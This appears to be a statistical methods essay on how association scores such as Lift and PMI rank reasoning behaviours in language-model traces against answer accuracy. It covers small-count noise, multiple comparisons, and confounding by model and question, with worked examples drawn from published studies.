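| Behaviour | Prevalence, thinking models | Prevalence, comparison models | Lift, text | Lift, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 21.5–55.2% | 3.3–14.9% | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Hypothesis testing | 21.6–51.5% | 3.7–17.6% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | 25.0–85.1% | 3.9–27.5% | −13.9 | −16.1 |
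| Confidence calibration | 18.3–66.1% | 24.5–67.9% | +79.6 | +72.2 |

Thinking models correct themselves, test hypotheses and express doubt far more often than the comparison models, partly because their traces are longer. Of these three behaviours, only self-correction has a clearly positive Lift. Confidence calibration has a very large Lift, but thinking models show it about as often as the comparison models do (in 66.1% and 67.9% of traces on MATH-500, for example). Nyandwi and colleagues call this mismatch an "Amplification-Lift Gap".

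This finding is about what changes with training, and it doesn't support the claim that models show helpful behaviours less often than others. On the text benchmarks, more common behaviours tend to have higher Lifts. The three behaviours with the lowest Lift are also the three rarest, each appearing in less than a quarter of traces. Knowledge alignment, which means using the right facts and methods for the subject, has the highest Lift (+80.3) and appears in 64.0% of traces. Citing evidence from the question has a Lift of +49.1 and appears in 81.7%.

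The size of the gap also depends on how amplification is measured. Nyandwi and colleagues call a behaviour amplified if it is at least three times as common in thinking models, but a behaviour that already appears in more than a third of the comparison models' traces cannot triple. Confidence calibration is above a third on five of the six benchmarks. The contrast with self-correction is still clear in percentage points, since self-correction is 18 to 51 points more common in thinking models, while the difference for confidence calibration ranges from −6 to +17 points.

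The contrast is weaker for self-awareness (recognising that information is missing). This behaviour has one of the three highest Lifts on both text and images, and it is more common in thinking models on all six benchmarks, by 27 points on MathVista and 20 on MMMU. But Nyandwi and colleagues count it as largely unchanged. Reasoning training evidently goes with increases in some high-Lift behaviours, though the largest increases are in other behaviours.

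### The same results as PMI

The published counts are enough to convert Lift into PMI. Evidence citation appears in 6,763 of the 8,282 text traces, and 70.9% of those are correct, compared with 21.8% of the 1,519 traces without it. Overall accuracy is therefore (6,763 × 0.709 + 1,519 × 0.218) / 8,282, or 61.9%, and the PMI of evidence citation is log(0.709 / 0.619), or 0.136 nats. The table gives the same calculation for all nine behaviours.

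| Behaviour | Prevalence | Accuracy with it | Accuracy without it | Lift | PMI (nats) | Highest possible PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment | 64.0% | 90.8% | 10.5% | +80.3 | 0.383 | 0.447 |
| Confidence calibration | 52.7% | 99.6% | 20.0% | +79.6 | 0.476 | 0.480 |
| Self-awareness | 36.9% | 95.2% | 42.5% | +52.7 | 0.431 | 0.480 |
| Goal tracking | 71.7% | 76.8% | 24.3% | +52.5 | 0.216 | 0.333 |
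| Evidence citation | 81.7% | 70.9% | 21.8% | +49.1 | 0.136 | 0.203 |
| Planning | 80.1% | 67.1% | 40.8% | +26.3 | 0.081 | 0.222 |
| Self-correction | 24.2% | 71.3% | 58.9% | +12.4 | 0.141 | 0.480 |
| Hypothesis testing | 21.9% | 62.7% | 61.7% | +1.0 | 0.013 | 0.480 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | 24.2% | 51.4% | 65.3% | −13.9 | −0.186 | 0.480 |

Evidence citation and self-correction have almost the same PMI because accuracy with either behaviour is about 71%. But the Lift of evidence citation is four times as large, because traces that don't cite evidence mostly fail, while traces without self-correction are correct nearly as often as traces overall.

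Self-correction ranks seventh of the nine behaviours by Lift and fifth by PMI, where it moves above evidence citation and planning, the two most common behaviours. The rank correlation with prevalence is 0.48 for Lift and 0.25 for PMI. Nine behaviours are too few to draw much from either correlation, but the correlation is lower for PMI, as the arithmetic predicts. A researcher who used PMI would therefore see a greater mismatch between the behaviours that are common and those associated with success.

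Lift also needs careful interpretation when a behaviour is very common. The lift of +49.1 for evidence citation depends on the 18% of traces that lack it, and those may be unusual in other ways. Even if citing evidence caused the whole difference, adding it to every trace would raise accuracy by only 9 points, from 61.9% to 70.9%. Under the same assumption, adding self-correction to every trace would raise accuracy by a similar amount, 9.4 points.

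### Training stage and model size

Released models have been through several stages of training, so comparing them doesn't show which stage produced the extra self-correction. Nyandwi and colleagues compared earlier thinking and instruct versions of OLMo-3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Both versions shared a 7-billion-parameter base model and had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. In 1,443 traces on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, the thinking version corrected itself in 34.5% of traces, tested hypotheses in 22.7% and acknowledged uncertainty in 33.1%. The instruct version did each of these in 1.0%.

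The Lifts were similar to those in the main study. In the thinking version, they were +81.0 for knowledge alignment and +67.4 for confidence calibration, compared with +16.4 for self-correction, −6.1 for hypothesis testing and −16.3 for uncertainty acknowledgment. Neither version had yet gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when the answers it produces are correct. OLMo-3's habit of doubting and correcting itself therefore seems to begin with the examples it imitated. Reinforcement learning may strengthen the habit later, but it was not needed to create the gap.

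The gap is also present in larger models. Nyandwi and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on MathVista.

| | Thinking, 2B | Instruct, 2B | Thinking, 32B | Instruct, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | 64.0% | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.3% |
| Hypothesis testing | 17.3% | 2.0% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | 66.7% | 8.3% | 43.7% | 15.3% |
| Confidence calibration | 40.7% | 32.0% | 71.7% | 78.0% |
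| Accuracy | 72.0% | 53.7% | 83.3% | 81.7% |

The 32B thinking model corrects itself more than five times as often as the instruct model, but its accuracy is less than two points higher. The Lift of self-correction falls from +30.0 at 2B to +5.9 at 32B, while the Lift of confidence calibration rises from +57.7 to +68.7.

Some of the fall comes from combining the traces of both models. At 2B, the thinking model is much more accurate and also writes most of the self-correcting traces. This would produce a Lift of about 12 points even if self-correction made no difference within either model. At 32B, the same effect adds about one point. Without this effect, Lift would still fall from roughly 18 points to 5.

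Seven frontier models from five providers gave a similar ranking of behaviours on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Knowledge alignment had a Lift of +84.2, confidence calibration +77.9, self-correction +14.1, hypothesis testing −2.5 and uncertainty acknowledgment −23.2. These figures come from the responses shown to users. They support the ranking by Lift, but they don't show what training amplified, because the models were not compared with instruct models.

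### What more of a behaviour would do

Even a reliable Lift is an average over the traces in which a model showed a behaviour, but the under-use argument depends on what would happen if the model used it in the other traces. If models already use a behaviour mainly where it fits, adding it elsewhere could achieve nothing or do harm. Conversely, a behaviour with a Lift near zero may be essential on the problems where models use it, if those problems are hard enough to lower its average.

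An experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) shows how this can happen. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was given problems in arithmetic modulo 11, with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols so that it could not rely on familiar sums. In evaluation problems, the model had to find the result of applying a series of operations to a starting number. In inversion problems, it had to find the starting number from the operations and the result. The model learned two strategies from worked examples: forward reasoning, which takes the operations in order, and backward reasoning, which starts at the end and undoes them. The strategy used in each example was chosen at random.

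At first, the model also chose between the strategies more or less at random. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning on longer problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy on these problems rose from 47.0% to 95.7%, mainly because it learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. Its ability to carry out the strategies also improved, but more slowly.

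They repeated the training with 50%, 75% or 90% evaluation problems, and each time the share of forward reasoning ended up at about the same percentage. The model was choosing the strategy that suited each problem. In the 90% case, forward reasoning grew from about half of traces to nine in ten because most of the problems suited it, but strategy counts alone could make this look like a general preference for forward reasoning.

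Association scores would be misleading both before and after this training. Models trained on a single strategy give a rough estimate of how well each strategy works on the longer problems before reinforcement learning. Forward reasoning solved 97.1% of evaluation problems and 10.7% of inversion problems, while backward reasoning solved 11.9% and 38.9%. If a model chose between them at random on an equal mixture of the two problem types, forward reasoning would be correct 53.9% of the time and backward reasoning 25.4%, a Lift of 28.5 points for forward reasoning. A model that followed this score and always reasoned forward would be 53.9% accurate, whereas one that matched the strategy to the problem would be 68.0% accurate.

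After reinforcement learning, the model solved 97.1% of evaluation problems and 94.1% of inversion problems. If it always used the right strategy for the problem, forward reasoning would have a Lift of only 3 points and a PMI of about 0.02, which would make it look almost irrelevant. But after the same training, a model that could only reason forward solved 11.0% of inversion problems, and one that could only reason backward solved 11.6% of evaluation problems. Both strategies were necessary, and using either one more often would have made the model worse.

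*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning works largely by selecting among reasoning patterns. It compared models' answers to the same questions before and after training, sorting the answers by reasoning pattern. Training mostly moved models towards patterns with high success rates, while each pattern's success rate sometimes hardly changed. This is evidence that models don't generally under-use what works, at least for whole patterns of reasoning and after training that rewards correct answers.

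None of this proves that thinking models correct themselves or express doubt in the right places. The arithmetic task had only two strategies, and each was clearly better on one type of problem. Selection during reinforcement learning also can't explain the gap in OLMo-3, which existed before that training. There are some signs that models use these behaviours when they need them. Self-correction is strongly associated with reaching a correct answer after an error, and the larger Qwen3-VL thinking models, for which the questions are easier, express less doubt. To show that a model under-uses a behaviour, a study would need to show that the behaviour raises accuracy on problems where the model currently leaves it out.

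In the revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues put more weight on when models use each element. Forward chaining, or reasoning from known facts towards the goal, is among the elements that best predict success. It is also the most common first element, opening 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on diagnosis problems. But the sequences most associated with success begin with selective attention, in which the model picks out the relevant details, and build the solution afterwards. Li and colleagues still conclude that capable models have the elements that predict success but "do not deploy them naturally". If the problem is that models start solving too early, counting the traces that contain forward chaining or selective attention wouldn't reveal it, because a trace can contain both in the wrong order.

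## Rare behaviours and small counts

PMI depends on the proportions in the two-by-two table, not on the number of traces. It can be very misleading for a rare behaviour, because a proportion based on a handful of traces may be far from the true one.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 traces are correct. Behaviour C appears in only three traces, all of them correct. Behaviour D appears in 500 traces, of which 450 are correct. C has a PMI of log(1 / 0.60), or 0.511, the highest possible score at this accuracy. D has a PMI of log(0.90 / 0.60), or 0.405. PMI therefore ranks C first, although the evidence for D is far stronger.

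If C were unrelated to success, each of its traces would still have a 60% chance of being correct, and all three would be correct 21.6% of the time. Among 50 irrelevant behaviours that each appear in three traces, about 11 would score 0.511 and rank above D, while about three would appear only in incorrect traces and score minus infinity. Rare behaviours therefore tend to appear at both ends of a PMI ranking, although PPMI hides the bottom end.

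This problem is old in research on words. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, warned that mutual information computed directly from small counts tends to be too high. *Beneath (or beyond) the surface* (2020), which looks for recurring chord patterns in music, also notes that chords can get a fairly high PMI after occurring together just once.

NPMI reverses the order of the two behaviours, giving C 0.088 and D 0.508. NPMI is not a test of significance, so this reversal does not correct for weak evidence. If the same proportions came from a million traces, C would appear in 3,000 of them, all correct. Chance could not plausibly produce that result, but C's NPMI would still be 0.088 because C is rare.

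### An interval for PMI

For a rare behaviour, nearly all the uncertainty in PMI comes from the accuracy of the few traces that contain it. C's three traces hardly affect the overall accuracy, so holding it fixed at 60% is reasonable.

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval leaves out success rates that would make the observed result too unlikely. If the true success rate with C were p, three correct traces out of three would have probability p³. This falls to 2.5% at p = 0.29, which is the lower limit, and the upper limit is 1. Dividing both limits by the overall success rate of 0.60 and taking natural logarithms gives a PMI between about −0.72 and 0.51, so C could be associated with failure, with success or with neither.

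For D, the same method gives a success rate between 0.87 and 0.92 and a PMI between 0.37 and 0.43. But D appears in half of all traces, so its success rate and the overall accuracy vary together. Allowing for this widens the PMI interval to roughly 0.36 to 0.45, which is still far from zero.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several kinds of interval on simulated test results. They found that exact intervals were wider than necessary and recommended the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For C, the Wilson interval runs from 0.44 to 1. In PMI, this is −0.31 to 0.51, which also includes zero.

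The textbook method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors fails here. The standard error is zero when every trace is correct, so the interval for C's success rate would be exactly 100% at both ends. Bootstrapping, which recalculates a score on many random resamples of the data, has the same problem because C has perfect accuracy in every resample that contains it.

The exact interval also shows how many traces a rare behaviour needs. At 60% overall accuracy, a behaviour whose traces are all correct must appear in at least eight traces before the interval excludes a PMI of zero. At 80% accuracy, it must appear in at least 17.

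### Smoothing and minimum counts

Smoothing pulls a score towards zero when little evidence supports it. A simple method is to add imaginary traces, called pseudo-traces, that contain the behaviour and have the overall accuracy. With ten pseudo-traces at 60% accuracy, C has 9 correct traces out of 13, and its PMI falls to log(0.692 / 0.60), or 0.143. D has 456 correct traces out of 510 and a PMI of 0.399.

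| Pseudo-traces added | PMI of C | PMI of D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.511 | 0.405 |
| 2 | 0.336 | 0.404 |
| 10 | 0.143 | 0.399 |
| 50 | 0.037 | 0.375 |

Two pseudo-traces are enough to put D first. Choosing how many to add requires a judgement about how strong associations usually are, and the choice affects C's score a lot and D's very little. If a behaviour's smoothed score depends heavily on this choice, there isn't enough data to say much about that behaviour.

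Bayesian intervals work similarly. The one Bowyer and colleagues use adds one correct and one incorrect observation, which pulls the estimate towards 50% instead of towards the overall accuracy.

Research on words offers several other remedies. *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings* (2020) describes a discount factor that Pantel and Lin proposed in 2002 and that multiplies PMI. The factor is close to 1 when both events are frequent and close to 0 when either is very rare, as *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* (2012) explains. Levy and colleagues instead raise the count of each context word to a power and recalculate the probabilities. This increases the estimated probability of rare words, which lowers their PMI. Their method is harder to apply to traces because it divides a total among competing words, while one trace can contain many behaviours.

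A cruder option is to leave out scores based on too few traces. When Nyandwi and colleagues split their traces by length, they left a cell blank if fewer than 20 traces had the behaviour or fewer than 20 lacked it. Li and colleagues describe PPMI and NPMI without mentioning a minimum count or smoothing. A minimum of 20 removes cases like C, but the remaining scores can still be noisy. At 60% accuracy, the PMI of a behaviour that appears in 20 traces has a standard error of about 0.18.

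### Likelihood-ratio tests

Dunning proposed ranking word pairs by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much evidence there is for an association. For traces, the test compares two explanations of the data. In one, traces with and without the behaviour have the same accuracy, p. In the other, they have different accuracies, p₁ and p₂. The statistic is:

G² = 2 [ log L(p₁, k₁, n₁) + log L(p₂, k₂, n₂) − log L(p, k₁, n₁) − log L(p, k₂, n₂) ]

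Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of traces with and without the behaviour, k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of correct traces in each group, and log L(p, k, n) = k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p). If the behaviour is unrelated to success, G² exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. G² is 3.1 for C and 410 for D.

Dunning tried the likelihood ratio on 31,777 words of text from the Union Bank of Switzerland. It ranked pairs such as "the swiss", "can be" and "mineral water" near the top. The older chi-squared statistic gave its highest scores to pairs that occurred only once, such as "window frames". PMI would also give its highest possible score to two words that each occur once, side by side. Of the 2,693 pairs, 2,682 were too rare for the chi-squared test to be valid, and the other 11 all contained "the".

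The 3.84 threshold is an approximation, and it is less reliable with only three traces. C's score of 3.1 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08, while Fisher's exact test, which Dunning suggested might work even better, gives 0.28. The exact test is safer for very rare behaviours.

Researchers need PMI to measure the size of an association as well as G² to measure the evidence for it, because G² grows with the number of traces. Suppose a behaviour appears in half of 100,000 traces, with 61% accuracy when it is present and 59% when it is absent. G² is about 42, which is very strong evidence for an association, but the association is tiny, with a PMI of 0.017.

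Damani (2013), in *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence*, combined the two in one score. It compares the actual count with the expected count plus a margin for chance:

cPMI = log [ n(b, success) / ( n(b) × P(success) + √n(b) × √(−ln δ / 2) ) ]

In this formula, n(b) is the number of traces with the behaviour, n(b, success) is the number of those that are correct, and δ limits the probability that chance alone would exceed the margin. With δ at 0.05, C's expected count rises from 1.8 to 3.9, and its score is −0.27. D's expected count rises from 300 to 327, and its score is 0.32. C's negative score means that three correct traces are too few to rule out chance, not that C is associated with failure.

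### Why average PPMI is positive under pure noise

If a behaviour is unrelated to success, its measured PMI will sometimes be above zero and sometimes below, and over many samples the errors roughly cancel. PPMI keeps only the positive errors, so its average is above zero even though the true PMI is zero.

If the errors in PMI follow a normal distribution, an irrelevant behaviour has an average PPMI of about 0.4 standard errors. The standard error of PMI for a rare behaviour is approximately √[(1 − a) / (n × a)], where a is the overall accuracy and n is the number of traces with the behaviour. With 20 traces and 60% accuracy, the standard error is 0.18 and the average PPMI is about 0.07. Averaging over many such behaviours makes the result less variable but doesn't bring it closer to zero.

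Noise from small counts affects comparisons between problem types, because Li and colleagues have far more data on some types than on others. Their 16 text models attempted 6,061 algorithmic problems (about 97,000 traces) but only 84 diagnosis-solution problems (identifying what is wrong and recommending a remedy). Noise therefore raises average PPMI more on diagnosis-solution problems, which is in the same direction as their finding that elements predict success better on less structured problems.

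The effect is probably too small to explain that finding. If the traces were independent, an irrelevant element would have an average PPMI of about 0.01 if it appeared in half of the diagnosis-solution traces, and about 0.10 if it appeared in only 20 of them. Li and colleagues found a gap of about 0.21 between well-structured and intermediate problems. Most of their elements are common enough for the bias to be nearer 0.01 than 0.10. The bias disappears for elements with a strong positive association, because clipping hardly affects them.

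### Traces that share a question

The calculations so far treat every trace as a separate piece of evidence, but the 1,344 traces come from 16 models answering the same 84 diagnosis-solution problems. If a problem is easy, most of the models will get it right, and its wording may lead many of them to show the same behaviour. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, describes pseudoreplication, the mistake of counting repeated measurements as independent.

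A standard correction from survey research is to divide the number of traces by the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), which gives the equivalent number of independent traces. Here n is the number of traces per question and ρ is the correlation between outcomes on the same question. With 16 traces per question, 1,344 traces are equivalent to 1,344 independent traces if ρ is 0 and to 84 if ρ is 1.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example between these extremes. The probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes ρ one third. If the 16 models behaved like repeated attempts by one such model, the design effect would be 6, and the 1,344 traces would carry as much information as 224 independent ones. Adding models could never raise that number above 252, so researchers would need more questions to learn much more.

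Miller found that allowing for shared passages made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. For PMI, the size of the correction also depends on how the behaviour is spread across questions. Three traces of C from three different questions are close to three separate observations, but three from the same question may provide little more information than one.

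Researchers can allow for this by resampling questions instead of traces:

1. Draw 84 questions at random from the 84, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all 16 traces for each question drawn, and count them again each time the question is repeated.
3. Recalculate the prevalence, the overall accuracy and the PMI.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the PMI values as the interval.

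*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides software that resamples whole groups in this way. Resampling can't give a useful interval for a behaviour like C, because its accuracy is 100% in every resample that contains it. The method also needs a reasonable number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that standard errors adjusted for clustering gave unreliable intervals in small samples, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. The 84 diagnosis-solution problems exceed that minimum, but the 16 models don't, so conclusions about models in general are less certain than conclusions about these 16.

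Existing studies handle small counts inconsistently. Li and colleagues used Mann–Whitney tests, which treat every trace as independent, to compare correct and incorrect traces on 30 problems that both people and models solved. To compare story problems with case analysis, they instead used a statistical model that allows for differences between problems and between reasoners. The second approach is more convincing with so few problems.

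Damani tested PMI on eight sets of human word associations, with and without the margin for chance, counting either every occurrence of a word pair or only the documents that contained it. The margin combined with document counts did best, and accounted for all of the improvement over plain PMI. Reporting how many questions a behaviour appears in, next to the number of traces, would be a safeguard similar to counting documents.

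### Choosing the highest of many scores

The more scores a researcher calculates, the more likely it is that some will be high by chance. If none of 28 behaviours were related to success, independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 76% of the time.

The number of scores grows quickly once order matters. Li and colleagues build their "successful" topologies by repeatedly following the edge (a link between two elements) with the highest NPMI. Their 28 elements form 756 ordered pairs, and an edge can show that one passage follows another, contains it or covers nearly the same text. These three types allow 2,268 directed edges for each type of problem.

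The highest score in such a search is likely to be overstated. Up to 81 edges can leave the first element, since there are 27 other elements and three edge types. Suppose none of these edges is related to success, each appears in 20 traces, and overall accuracy is 60%. An edge would appear in 12 correct traces on average, but the highest-scoring edge would appear in about 17, giving it a PMI of about 0.35. Its NPMI would be only about 0.09 in a set of 1,000 traces, but a rule that takes the highest positive score would still select it.

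The effect of chance on the published topologies depends on the amount of data. On algorithmic problems, with about 97,000 traces, chance should add little to any reasonably common edge. The topologies for models on case analysis in the smaller human–model comparison are much less reliable, because they come from 150 traces on ten problems. The "successful" one includes goal management, which is present in roughly 28 traces (a rate of 0.19).

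Corrections for multiple tests make it harder to call a result significant. Holm's method sorts the p-values of 28 tests from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 / 28, the next with 0.05 / 27 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It finds the largest rank k for which the k-th smallest p-value is no more than 0.05 × k / 28, and accepts the first k results. This limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to 5%.

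A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison made, including unreported ones. Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on the knowledge test MMLU. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant, even though the test has 14,042 questions.

Li and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg method when they compare how strongly each of the 28 elements is present in correct and incorrect traces. Twelve elements are significantly more present in the correct traces of both people and models. Li and colleagues apply no such test to their topologies, where any edge with a positive NPMI is eligible.

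Correcting p-values also doesn't lower the selected score. To measure the association more accurately, researchers can choose the best edge using half of the questions and then measure it on the other half. In the example above, the selected edge would fall to about 12 correct traces out of 20 and a PMI near zero. They must split by question, because otherwise traces of the same easy problem could raise the score in both halves. Nyandwi and colleagues take this precaution when they train simple classifiers to detect behaviours from a model's internal activity. Li and colleagues tested prompts built from their topologies on problems from the same collection that had supplied the topologies, so this wasn't a held-out check.

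When there are few questions, splitting the data can leave a rare behaviour out of one half entirely. The 84 diagnosis-solution problems would be split into halves of 42, and a behaviour that appeared in three traces, each on a different problem, would be missing from one half about a quarter of the time.

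## Confounding by model, question, length and difficulty

Collecting more traces reduces errors from small counts, but not confounding. A confounder, such as question difficulty, affects both whether a behaviour appears and whether the answer is correct. If a model expresses more doubt on hard questions and also gets more of them wrong, doubt will be associated with wrong answers even if expressing it has no effect on the answer. The same can happen when some models show a behaviour more often and are also more accurate.

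### Pooling traces from different models

Suppose a weak model and a strong model each write 1,000 traces. A behaviour appears in 20% of the weak model's traces and 80% of the strong model's, and within each model it is unrelated to success. The table shows the result of pooling the traces for two sets of invented accuracies.

| | Large gap between models | Smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the weak model | 5% | 45% |
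| Accuracy of the strong model | 85% | 80% |
| Accuracy of all traces | 45% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy of traces with the behaviour | 69% | 73% |
| PMI (nats) | 0.427 | 0.155 |

PMI is positive in both cases because most of the traces with the behaviour come from the strong model. It is nearly three times as high in the first case, although each model shows the behaviour at the same rate in both cases and the behaviour doesn't affect either model's accuracy.

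Differences between models could affect the finding that cognitive elements predict success better on less structured problems. Li and colleagues calculate PPMI for each problem type and don't mention separating it by model. If they pooled their 16 text models, they combined models that differ both in how often they show the elements and in accuracy. Most of the models show at least 25 of the 28 elements reasonably often, but DeepScaleR-1.5B shows only 15, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B shows 16, and DeepHermes-3, the least accurate model overall, shows 8. Accuracy also varies more between models on intermediate and ill-structured problems than on well-structured ones, so pooling would tend to raise PPMI most on the less structured problems.

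With only three such models out of 16, the effect is probably much smaller than in the table. Suppose an irrelevant element appears in 60% of the traces of 13 models that are 65% accurate, and in 20% of the traces of three weaker models. The pooled PMI is 0.10 if the weaker models are 15% accurate, and 0.05 if they are 40% accurate. The difference between these two values is about a quarter of the 0.21 gap between well-structured and intermediate problems. Differences among the other 13 models could make it larger or smaller. Finding out requires calculating PPMI for each model and then averaging.

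Nyandwi and colleagues do report Lift separately for thinking models and for the comparison models. Some of the pooled values are misleading.

| Lift, in percentage points | All models | Thinking models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty acknowledgment, text | −13.9 | −14.5 | −24.4 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment, images | −16.1 | −30.2 | −24.8 |
| Self-correction, images | +20.1 | +24.5 | +3.2 |
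| Planning, images | +6.6 | +12.7 | −3.4 |

For uncertainty acknowledgment, the pooled Lift is closer to zero than the Lift in either group. On the image benchmarks, thinking models express doubt several times as often as the comparison models, and they are also more accurate (about 57% against 49%, averaged over the questions). Doubtful traces do much worse within each group, but pooling makes this gap look smaller because more of the doubtful traces come from the more accurate models. Planning has a positive Lift in one group and a slightly negative one in the other, so its pooled Lift doesn't describe either group.

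The overall ranking of behaviours is more robust. When Nyandwi and colleagues calculated Lift separately for each model, confidence calibration and knowledge alignment usually ranked near the top, and hypothesis testing and uncertainty acknowledgment near the bottom.

### Pooling traces from different questions

Differences between questions can distort an association even more than differences between models. In an invented example, one model writes 100 traces on an easy question and 100 on a hard one.

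| | Traces with the behaviour | Correct | Traces without it | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 10 | 10 (100%) | 90 | 81 (90%) |
| Hard question | 60 | 24 (40%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| Both | 70 | 34 (48.6%) | 130 | 93 (71.5%) |

On each question, traces with the behaviour are correct 10 percentage points more often than traces without it. In the pooled data they are correct 23 points less often, and PMI is log(0.486 / 0.635), or −0.268. The sign reverses because the model mostly shows the behaviour on the hard question. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds within every group disappears or changes sign when the groups are combined.

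PMI splits exactly into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from differences within them. Let E be the accuracy that traces with the behaviour would have if each one had the average accuracy for its question. Then:

PMI(b, success) = log [ P(success | b) / E ] + log [ E / P(success) ]

The easy question has an average accuracy of 91% and the hard one 36%, so E is (10 × 0.91 + 60 × 0.36) / 70, or 0.439. The within-question part is log(0.486 / 0.439), or 0.102, and the part due to the choice of questions is log(0.439 / 0.635), or −0.370. The two parts add up to −0.268. The same formula works for models if E uses each model's average accuracy. In the earlier example with two models, the within-model part is zero and the PMI comes entirely from which model wrote the trace.

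Models change their behaviour with difficulty. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* compares olympiad-level problems with grade-school word problems. When Qwen3-32B reasons at length, it spends 10.5% of its tokens on verification on the olympiad problems and 55.9% on the grade-school ones, while exploration falls from 11.6% to 3.5%. Pooling the two sets would make verification look helpful and exploration look harmful for this model, even if neither affected its answers. DeepSeek-R1's verification doesn't rise on the easier problems (10.2% on the hard ones, 8.2% on the easy ones), so an adjustment based on one model's behaviour wouldn't necessarily work for another.

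### Conditional PMI and stratified estimates

Conditional PMI measures the association within a single question q:

PMI(b, success | q) = log [ P(success | b, q) / P(success | q) ]

The PMI is log(1 / 0.91), or 0.094, on the easy question and log(0.40 / 0.36), or 0.105, on the hard one. Weighting each question by its number of traces with the behaviour gives an average of 0.104. Conditional PMI is awkward when each question has only a few traces, because the average becomes minus infinity if every trace with the behaviour fails on even one question.

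A stratified estimate also makes its comparisons within groups and then combines them, but it can use a measure that copes better with small counts. The simplest is the accuracy difference. It is 10 points on both questions, so the average is 10 points whatever the weights. Another is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio:

OR = Σ (s₁ × f₀ / n) / Σ (f₁ × s₀ / n)

For each question, s₁ and f₁ are the numbers of correct and incorrect traces with the behaviour, s₀ and f₀ are the corresponding numbers without it, and n is the total. In the example, the Mantel–Haenszel estimate is (0.9 + 6.72) / (0 + 4.32), or 1.76, so the behaviour is associated with higher odds of a correct answer, whereas the odds ratio from the pooled table is 0.38. The Mantel–Haenszel estimate is finite even though no trace with the behaviour failed on the easy question.

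A within-question comparison can use only questions where the behaviour appears in some of the model's traces but not others, and these questions may be unusual. Among them, questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute nothing to the odds ratio, but they count as zero in an average of accuracy differences and pull that average towards zero.

### Several traces of the same question

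Nyandwi and colleagues made this kind of comparison with two 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, one thinking and one instruct. Each model wrote eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems. For each problem that had traces both with and without a behaviour, they subtracted the accuracy of the traces without it from the accuracy of the traces with it. They then averaged these differences across problems. The table gives the averages in percentage points and the number of problems used for each.

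| Behaviour | Thinking model | Problems | Instruct model | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge alignment | +59.6 | 110 | +72.8 | 91 |
| Goal tracking | +40.5 | 112 | +43.4 | 99 |
| Confidence calibration | +30.5 | 189 | +51.8 | 145 |
| Evidence citation | +29.9 | 78 | +26.8 | 54 |
| Self-correction | +26.7 | 132 | +7.8 | 180 |
| Self-awareness | +18.7 | 225 | +15.8 | 227 |
| Planning | +12.0 | 69 | +13.8 | 72 |
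| Hypothesis testing | +4.8 | 214 | +2.8 | 126 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | +0.6 | 222 | −9.4 | 115 |

Most of the associations remain within questions, so they can't be due only to easy questions bringing out certain behaviours. The main change is in uncertainty acknowledgment. Its pooled Lift on text was −13.9, but within questions the thinking model's difference is +0.6, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to +3.4. This would be expected if the thinking model mainly expresses doubt on questions it is likely to get wrong anyway. For the instruct model, the interval is −16.8 to −2.8, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the negative association.

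Self-correction shows the opposite pattern in the thinking model. Its within-question difference (+26.7) is larger than the pooled text Lift for thinking models (+16.5), which suggests that the use of self-correction on harder questions may hide some of its association with success in the pooled figure. These comparisons are rough because the pooled figures also include other models and benchmarks. Calculating the pooled and within-question differences from the same 2,000 traces would show the effect of the questions more clearly.

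For the thinking model, only 69 of the 250 problems had traces both with and without planning, so the +12.0 describes about a quarter of the set. Each problem counts equally in the average, even if only one of its eight traces lacks the behaviour.

The differences are generally smaller on MathVista, with models that take images. Knowledge alignment falls to +16.6 in the thinking model and +10.9 in the instruct model, and planning falls to +0.2 and +2.8. Self-correction (+15.3 and +6.2) and confidence calibration (+18.6 and +34.2) remain clearly positive.

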